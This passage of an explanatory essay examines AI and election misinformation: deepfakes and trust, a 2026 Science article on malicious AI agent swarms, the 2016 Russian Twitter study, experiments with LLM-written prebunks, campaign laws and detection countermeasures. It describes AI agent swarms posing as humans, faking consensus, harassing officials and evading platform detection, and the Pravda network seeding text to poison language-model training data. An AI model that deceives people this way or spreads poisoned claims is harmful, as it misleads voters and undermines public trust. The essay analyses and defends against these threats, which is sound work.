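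Damage to trust might not appear in vote totals either. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to fake a picture of a crowd at her rally (Jackson and Conroy, 2024, *Apocalypse later?*). A lie like this can work without any AI-made content, as long as the public knows that such fakes are possible. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, argues that the misuse of AI is eroding trust in elections over time, though it agrees that the worst predictions for 2024 did not come true. The evidence for lasting damage is thin. Simon and Altay found little sign of such doubt spreading through society, though they mention a small German experiment in which people who had seen deepfakes found all kinds of media less credible, even after learning that the videos were fake.

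### From botnets to swarms

The *Science* article of January 2026 concerns a threat that hardly figured in the 2024 debate. Van der Linden is one of its 22 authors, so the argument is not his alone. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents, meaning programs that can pursue a goal over many steps, with five features:

- They keep lasting identities and memories.
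- They work toward shared goals while varying their tone and content.
- They adapt in real time to people's reactions and to signals from the platform.
- They need little human oversight.
- They can operate across several platforms.

Older networks of fake accounts, or botnets, mostly post the same message many times on a fixed schedule so that a platform's ranking system treats it as popular. Campaigners used such copied messages to spread the claim that the 2020 election was stolen, according to *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025). Repetition also makes these accounts easier to detect, since independent people rarely post identical text at the same moment. The members of a swarm could each write differently, reply to what others say and stay in a community for months, so they would look much more like ordinary users.

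The main worry is false consensus. Agents could post the same view in many separate communities and like one another's posts, until people of all kinds seemed to agree. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence. They also point out that the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of many pooled judgments to beat an expert's, depends on those judgments being independent.

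A standard statistical formula makes the point about independence precise. If n opinions have errors that correlate with one another at ρ, they are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent opinions. With ρ = 0.1, a thousand opinions are worth about ten. A swarm under one operator has a ρ close to 1, so its thousand accounts are worth about one opinion, while readers may take them for a thousand.

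It is less certain that apparent agreement changes minds. Simon and Altay cite studies in which repeating a claim made it no more believable if people distrusted the source. When Trump repeated false statements, belief in them increased among Republicans and decreased among Democrats. A crowd of unknown accounts may therefore persuade few people. An account that has posted about local football for months before mentioning politics might be more persuasive, which is why lasting identities matter so much in the definition.

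### The harms the article calls conditional

Schroeder and colleagues warn that swarms could also harass journalists or politicians until they withdraw from public life, discourage particular groups from voting, or spread doubt about courts and election authorities until voters accept a postponed election. They add that people who suspect every stranger online is a bot might retreat into private groups, leaving public discussion to celebrities and large brands.

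The article presents these as possibilities, especially where platforms earn money from engagement whether or not it is authentic. It also names developments that could make them less severe, such as a return to professional news outlets. Platforms also have some reason to intervene, because they lose money if users leave.

There is already some evidence of one of the listed harms. A pro-Russian network known as Pravda has published duplicate articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that the articles will be collected as training text for language models. The models could then repeat the network's claims to their users. This shows an intention to influence AI models, but the operation is much simpler than a swarm.

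### The Russian operation of 2016

Schroeder and colleagues cite an awkward precedent for their warning, the fake American accounts that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran to influence the 2016 presidential election. At its height, the operation had a staff of 400 and published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week, according to Williams and colleagues. Schroeder and colleagues report in *Science* that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the agency's content on the platform, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

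The underlying study, *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023), linked the survey answers of 1,496 Americans to their Twitter feeds. Its finding is slightly different. 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures, which means that Russian posts appeared mostly in the feeds of the same few people, who need not have seen most of what the agency wrote. Strong Republicans, who were likely to vote for Trump anyway, had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

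Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between these posts and changes in people's opinions or votes. They estimated a shift in the vote of 0.18 points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 toward him. Even the top of that range is small. About 21% of American adults used Twitter, so if they voted at the same rate as everyone else, a 0.78-point shift among them would be 0.16% of all voters. Because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, the margin would change by about 0.33 points. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points, and Clinton needed to flip several states to win.

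The study was observational and covered only Twitter. It cannot rule out effects from hacked emails, other platforms or the long public argument about Russian interference, which may itself have damaged trust in the election.

Schroeder and colleagues respond that the operation had human limits on cost, speed and the ability to learn from failure, and that AI removes them. This is true of production, as DC Weekly showed. But if the Russian accounts had raised their output by the same factor of 2.4 and reached people in the same proportions, the average feed would have contained about ten of their posts a day instead of four, still far fewer than the 141 from news media and politicians. Most of the extra posts would also have gone to the same committed partisans. A swarm would have to reach different people to do better. Schroeder and colleagues argue that it could, by identifying and joining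 receptive communities, but the evidence from 2016 gives no way to test this.

### Are swarms already in use?

The real operations that Schroeder and colleagues describe do not meet their own definition of an AI swarm. Neither do the nine state-linked and other influence operations that the analytics company Graphika examined in a November 2025 study, some of which it connected to China and Russia. All nine increasingly used generative AI for text, images, video or translation, but often did so badly, according to NBC News' *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025). Propagandists clearly want to use AI, but making low-quality posts with it is far less advanced than running thousands of believable characters that cooperate for months.

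A swarm may also not be worth the effort. Simon and Altay observe that platforms and researchers often detect and publicize large influence operations, and that crude falsehoods already work well enough for most propagandists. A swarm would cost more to run than a copied message and would lose its carefully built identities if a platform exposed it. But exposure did not stop the people behind DC Weekly. Within months of the BBC's December 2023 report on the site, similar sites had appeared under the names of other American cities. Schroeder and colleagues add that some operators may even welcome being caught, since news of a hidden swarm would give people another reason to distrust what they read.

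## What van der Linden proposes, and how well it works

Van der Linden's main remedy is prebunking. He has also called for limits on AI in campaigns, and the swarm article he co-wrote proposes measures for platforms. Researchers have tested prebunking far more than the other two.

### How prebunking works

The idea comes from the American psychologist William McGuire, who argued in the early 1960s that people could build up resistance to persuasion as they do to disease. He gave people a weak argument against something they believed, along with reasons why the argument was wrong, much as a vaccine gives the body a weakened germ to practise on.

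A modern prebunk follows its opening warning with an example of misinformation that is too brief or exaggerated to convince many people, then refutes it with facts or by explaining the trick it uses. Some prebunks put the refutation before the example.

Van der Linden's early work dealt with single claims. In a 2017 study, according to 1619 Education, he warned people about a falsehood on climate science, then showed them both the falsehood and an accurate message about the scientific consensus. Their estimate of the share of scientists who agree still rose, to about 84%. The drawback is that every new falsehood needs its own prebunk.

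He and his colleagues therefore began teaching people to recognize the techniques that many falsehoods share. The game *Bad News* does this, and so do the videos in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, which cover scapegoating, false dilemmas and three other techniques. The videos use humorous, nonpolitical examples, including one from the cartoon *Family Guy*, so that viewers don't become defensive about their own party. These lessons can apply to claims nobody has made yet. But true stories can also use emotional language or attack someone's character, and researchers disagree about whether such signs reliably identify misinformation.

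### A prebunk of a voter-roll rumour

LLMs can avoid the older method's drawback because they can write a new prebunk for each claim in seconds. In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024), Linegar, Sinclair, van der Linden and a fourth author used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write prebunks for five rumours about US elections. They gave the model a false article, detailed instructions, and facts from the US government's cybersecurity agency. Linegar told Caltech, in *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation*, that it took many attempts to get the model to weaken the claims without repeating them word for word.

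One of the rumours was that voter rolls are full of ineligible people whose votes may have counted. The prebunk opens with a warning that "politically motivated actors" spread false information about elections. It then describes an invented news report in which more than 10,000 voters in "Midwest State" are at least 150 years old and officials are hiding this to cover up fraud.

According to the refutation, many registration systems enter a placeholder such as 1 January 1900 when a birth date is missing, which makes the voter look impossibly old. Even 2,000 such records in a state with 5 million registered voters would be only 0.04%. The prebunk also includes a note that officials regularly remove dead voters and duplicates, and advice to be wary of phrases like "massive fraud".

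Participants then read a real article from Breitbart, a right-wing American news site, which reported that 2,398 people on New Jersey's rolls appeared to be 105 or older. The figure may well be accurate, and the article misleads mainly by implying fraud, which makes it a more realistic test than the MIST's fabricated headlines. But the prebunk had an advantage, because the researchers had shown the model the article it had to counter. Someone preparing for a rumour that has not yet appeared would have to guess what it will say.

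### Two experiments with AI-written prebunks

In August 2024, Linegar and colleagues randomly assigned each of 4,293 registered US voters to one of the five rumours. About half read a prebunk and the others read a placebo article about remote work. Everyone then read the matching Breitbart article. On a scale from 0 to 10, average belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 in the placebo group and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 in the prebunked group. Most of the gap of about 0.5 points therefore comes from the prebunk stopping the article from persuading people, and very little from people giving up a belief they already held.

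The benefit depended on how convincing the false article was. The voter-roll article raised belief by 1.01 points in the placebo group and by 0.05 in the prebunked group. An article claiming that late changes in vote counts showed fraud did not persuade the placebo group, and the prebunk against it had no detectable effect. The researchers found no sign that prebunks backfired among Republicans, who believed the rumours most.

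A week later the effect on belief was smaller but still statistically significant. Confidence in the national vote count fell in both groups right after the false article, by 0.37 points with the placebo and 0.17 with the prebunk. After a week the researchers could no longer detect a difference between the groups. Caltech wrote in its summary that the effect on election confidence was still measurable after a week, but the researchers found a lasting effect only on belief in the rumours.

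Linegar and colleagues also report that prebunks written entirely by AI worked as well as those with human review, but the evidence for this is weak. Reviewers worked only on the prebunk about voter fraud, revising the instructions until the model's text needed no more edits. The model then wrote the other four without further review. Because the reviewed and unreviewed prebunks covered different rumours, the comparison cannot separate the effect of review from differences between the rumours. The experiment also had no prebunks written by people.

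It also didn't measure accuracy, which is a major reason to have a reviewer. The reviewed prebunk contains an error. It reports that a recount in Maricopa County, Arizona, gave Joe Biden 99 more votes and Donald Trump 261 fewer, out of 2.1 million ballots, and puts these changes at 0.0017% of the total, when the correct figure is 0.017%. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, but opponents could use it to embarrass an election office that published the text.

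*Royal Society Open Science* published the study in 2026 with more cautious claims than the preprint, which had claimed to offer a defence against false narratives "across all domains". The published abstract, reproduced in WashU's *Betsy Sinclair Publishes New Article on AI and Misinformation*, limits the conclusion to elections and says that AI can substantially reduce the human work on each rumour once the instructions are ready.

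*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports a second experiment by the same four authors, with 5,432 voters in the two weeks before the 2024 election. This time OpenAI's GPT-4o delivered the prebunk either as an article or in a conversation. The chatbot followed a script. One AI agent interpreted what the user typed, another decided whether to move to the next question, and a third wrote the reply. Participants then read two published articles containing false or misleading claims about voter rolls or noncitizen voting.

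The prebunks reduced belief in the rumours by 0.32 points immediately and by 0.20 when the researchers contacted participants again after the election. Before the election, confidence in the national count was 0.16 points higher than under placebo, but afterwards the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Trump's victory had raised Republicans' confidence by about a point, which would have made a small effect of the prebunks hard to detect.

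Belief in rumours on the topic participants had not read about fell by 0.48 points, at least as much as belief in the rumours the prebunk refuted. Linegar and colleagues interpret this as a sign of broader resistance. But if the prebunk worked mainly by refuting particular facts, as they also suggest, it should have had a larger effect on the topic it addressed. Participants may have become warier of all fraud claims, or guessed which answers the researchers hoped for.

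The experiment says little about whether conversation improves a prebunk, because only 624 people were in the article group and 4,808 in the chatbot group. The standard error of an estimate grows as the sample shrinks, roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The error for the whole sample was 0.054, so for the difference between the two formats it would be about

√(0.054² × 5,432/624 + 0.054² × 5,432/4,808) ≈ 0.17

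An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times its standard error, which here is 0.47 points. The researchers could expect to detect a difference between the two formats only if it was larger than the average effect of the prebunks. The article is much cheaper to deliver, so it is a sensible default until a better-balanced experiment compares the two.

Neither experiment tested protection against AI-made or tailored falsehoods. People wrote the articles used in the first experiment, and the second used articles that news outlets had already published. Participants also saw the prebunk just before the falsehood, and the follow-up surveys did not show them a new falsehood. A chatbot that argues for a false claim can answer objections and try another argument when one fails. A prebunk that refutes a fixed version of the claim might protect people much less against such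 a chatbot.

### Better judgement or more suspicion?

A reader can catch more falsehoods by becoming better at telling them from the truth, or simply by calling more things false. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar operators in the Second World War, separates the two. If H is the share of false items that people call false, and F is the share of true items that they wrongly call false, then

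d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a negative c means a tendency to call things false. These invented figures show how the same lesson could produce either result:

| Reader | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Afterwards, only more suspicious | 80% | 42% | 1.04 | −0.32 |
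| Afterwards, more accurate | 76% | 24% | 1.41 | 0 |

Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham argued in 2023 that *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, make players more suspicious of news but no better at telling true from false. They reanalysed earlier experiments and found that players caught more false stories but also called more true ones false. Stafford recounts in *Helping people spot misinformation* that another team collected new data in 2024 and also found more scepticism but no better discrimination.

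Van der Linden and his co-authors replied with a much larger reanalysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in total. It found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. Stafford finds this fairly persuasive but points out that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. Combining them would not remove any flaw they shared, such as false items that were unrealistically easy to spot. Settling the dispute will require new experiments by researchers outside the group, using falsehoods the group did not choose.

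*Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) gives each side some support. The researchers surveyed 19,735 people aged 45 or over. The team included van der Linden and staff of Google's Jigsaw unit, which helped make the videos. Participants watched a video about scapegoating, removing information from its context, or discrediting opponents, or, as a control, Lionel Messi's football highlights. They then judged posts such as "Local businesses failing because of teens' online shopping addiction!" and neutral posts on the same subjects.

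The 50-second videos slightly widened the gap in how manipulative people found the two kinds of post, by 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations. They improved people's ability to name the technique more, by 0.20 to 0.38. But viewers also named a technique in neutral posts more often than the control group did, when the correct answer was "None of the above". The videos did not change how manipulative viewers found the neutral posts, so viewers seem to have applied a newly learned label too readily rather than come to distrust ordinary posts.

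The videos also improved what Biddlestone and colleagues call sharing decisions, but mostly by making viewers more willing to share neutral posts. Viewers generally did not become less willing to share manipulative ones, and the long scapegoating video made them slightly more willing. This is disappointing if the aim is to slow the spread of falsehoods. The case for the videos is their reach, since the campaign before the 2024 European elections reached more than 120 million YouTube users. An effect this small could still matter at that scale if it lasted, but participants judged the posts just after watching.

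The experiments on AI-written prebunks provide some evidence that the prebunks do not make people suspicious of everything. In the first experiment, participants also became more confident in true statements about elections.

John Carey and colleagues found that a warning at the start of a prebunk can make it less effective. The warning about politically motivated actors may therefore have weakened the voter-roll prebunk. Linegar and colleagues cannot tell from their two experiments whether it did, because they did not test the same prebunk with and without its warning.

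Another approach is to warn people about AI itself. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) compared an advance warning designed to lower trust in AI-generated information with a later correction and with a short disclaimer like those platforms often use. If the warning lowers this trust, it could also make people doubt accurate AI text, including AI-written prebunks. It can help only readers who suspect that an AI wrote the text.

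### Laws on AI in campaigns

In the WIRED essay, van der Linden predicted that governments would "seriously limit—if not ban" the use of AI in political campaigns. Neither the United States nor the European Union has banned it, and most of their rules on it concern deception or disclosure.

In February 2024, soon after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices in robocalls are illegal, as The Journalist's Resource reported. The ruling was the strictest US federal measure, but it does not cover text, video or chatbots. It applies an older law on artificial voices, which allows such calls if the recipient has agreed to them. In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules on AI in campaign advertising, saying that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applied regardless of the technology.

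The states have done more, and by the end of 2025 more than half had passed laws on deceptive AI content in elections. Most of these laws require a label, while Texas and Minnesota prohibit some deepfakes shortly before a vote. Free-speech law limits what states can do. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes because it violated the First Amendment.

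European law limits microtargeting more directly. Since October 2025, an EU regulation has required political ads to carry labels that identify the sponsor. Campaigns may use personal data to target online ads only with the person's consent, and the regulation forbids profiling based on sensitive data such as religion or political opinions. These rules apply whether a person or a model wrote the ad. The EU's AI Act also requires disclosure of deepfakes. It classes AI systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which means extra obligations but not a ban.

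The prediction was therefore mostly wrong. A campaign in either place can still use an LLM to write its speeches, emails and ads. Limits on personal data protect privacy but are unlikely to make AI much less persuasive, since using such data added little to its persuasiveness in the largest experiment. Labelling laws are also little use against a covert foreign operation, which has no reason to obey them.

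The Munich Security Conference lists legislation among the reasons AI disinformation had little impact in 2024, along with companies' own rules and the norms of the campaign industry. How much the laws contributed is hard to judge, because many were new or narrow that year and AI content was also a small share of misinformation in countries with very different rules.

### Countermeasures against swarms

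Schroeder and colleagues do not expect to stop AI swarms altogether. They want to make them more expensive to run and easier to discover, and they are candid about the problems with their proposals:

| Measure | How it would work | Difficulty that the article acknowledges |
|---|---|---|
| Audited detection | Platforms search live traffic for coordination that is unlikely to be chance, with public audits | Swarms can imitate real grassroots movements, and governments could use the rules to punish platforms selectively |
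| "AI shields" | Users see labels on suspicious posts and can hide them | Swarms can file false reports against opponents and approve their own propaganda |
| Proof of origin | Passkeys or cryptographic credentials help show that an account is genuine | Many people lack identification, biometric checks threaten privacy, and verified accounts can fall to hijackers |
| Influence observatory | Researchers, civil-society groups and international bodies pool evidence and publish verified reports | Regulators would still have to act on the reports, and jurisdiction is complicated |
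| Cutting profits | Platforms pay nothing for swarm content and publish audited figures on bot traffic | Fake accounts inflate the engagement that earns platforms money |
| Labelled counter-messages | AI agents post clearly marked, accurate information where a campaign has been detected | Governments could use them to suppress dissent, and too many would drown out human voices |

The article calls the last of these perhaps the most dangerous. It also argues that helpful swarms could not simply outcompete malicious ones, because platforms often reward outrage and fear, and honest operators cannot use deception or pretend to be human.

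Most of these measures depend on detection, because a platform cannot label a swarm's posts, withhold its revenue or report it to an observatory until it has found the swarm. Even a good detector would flag many genuine accounts, because they far outnumber fake ones. Suppose that 1,000 of a million accounts belong to a swarm, and that a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine accounts. It would flag 950 swarm accounts and 9,990 genuine ones, so only about 9% of the flagged accounts would belong to the swarm. Looking for groups of accounts that act together should work better than judging each account alone, but real activists also act together. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to disclose promptly when they flag an account and to have a process for dealing with mistakes.

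Enforcement is another problem, because politicians may not want to restrict tools that help their own campaigns. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that platforms will act voluntarily, and suggest excluding those that refuse from advertising markets or app stores. That would give platforms a financial reason to comply, but it would also give whoever controls the exclusions considerable power over public debate.

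Proof of origin depends less on detection, and the article describes it as one of the most promising measures. To protect dissidents and whistleblowers, it suggests letting verified people post anonymously. It also mentions symbolic subscription fees. A fee of a dollar a month would cost an ordinary user $12 a year and the operator of 10,000 accounts $120,000. That might put a small commercial operator out of business, but a government could easily afford it.
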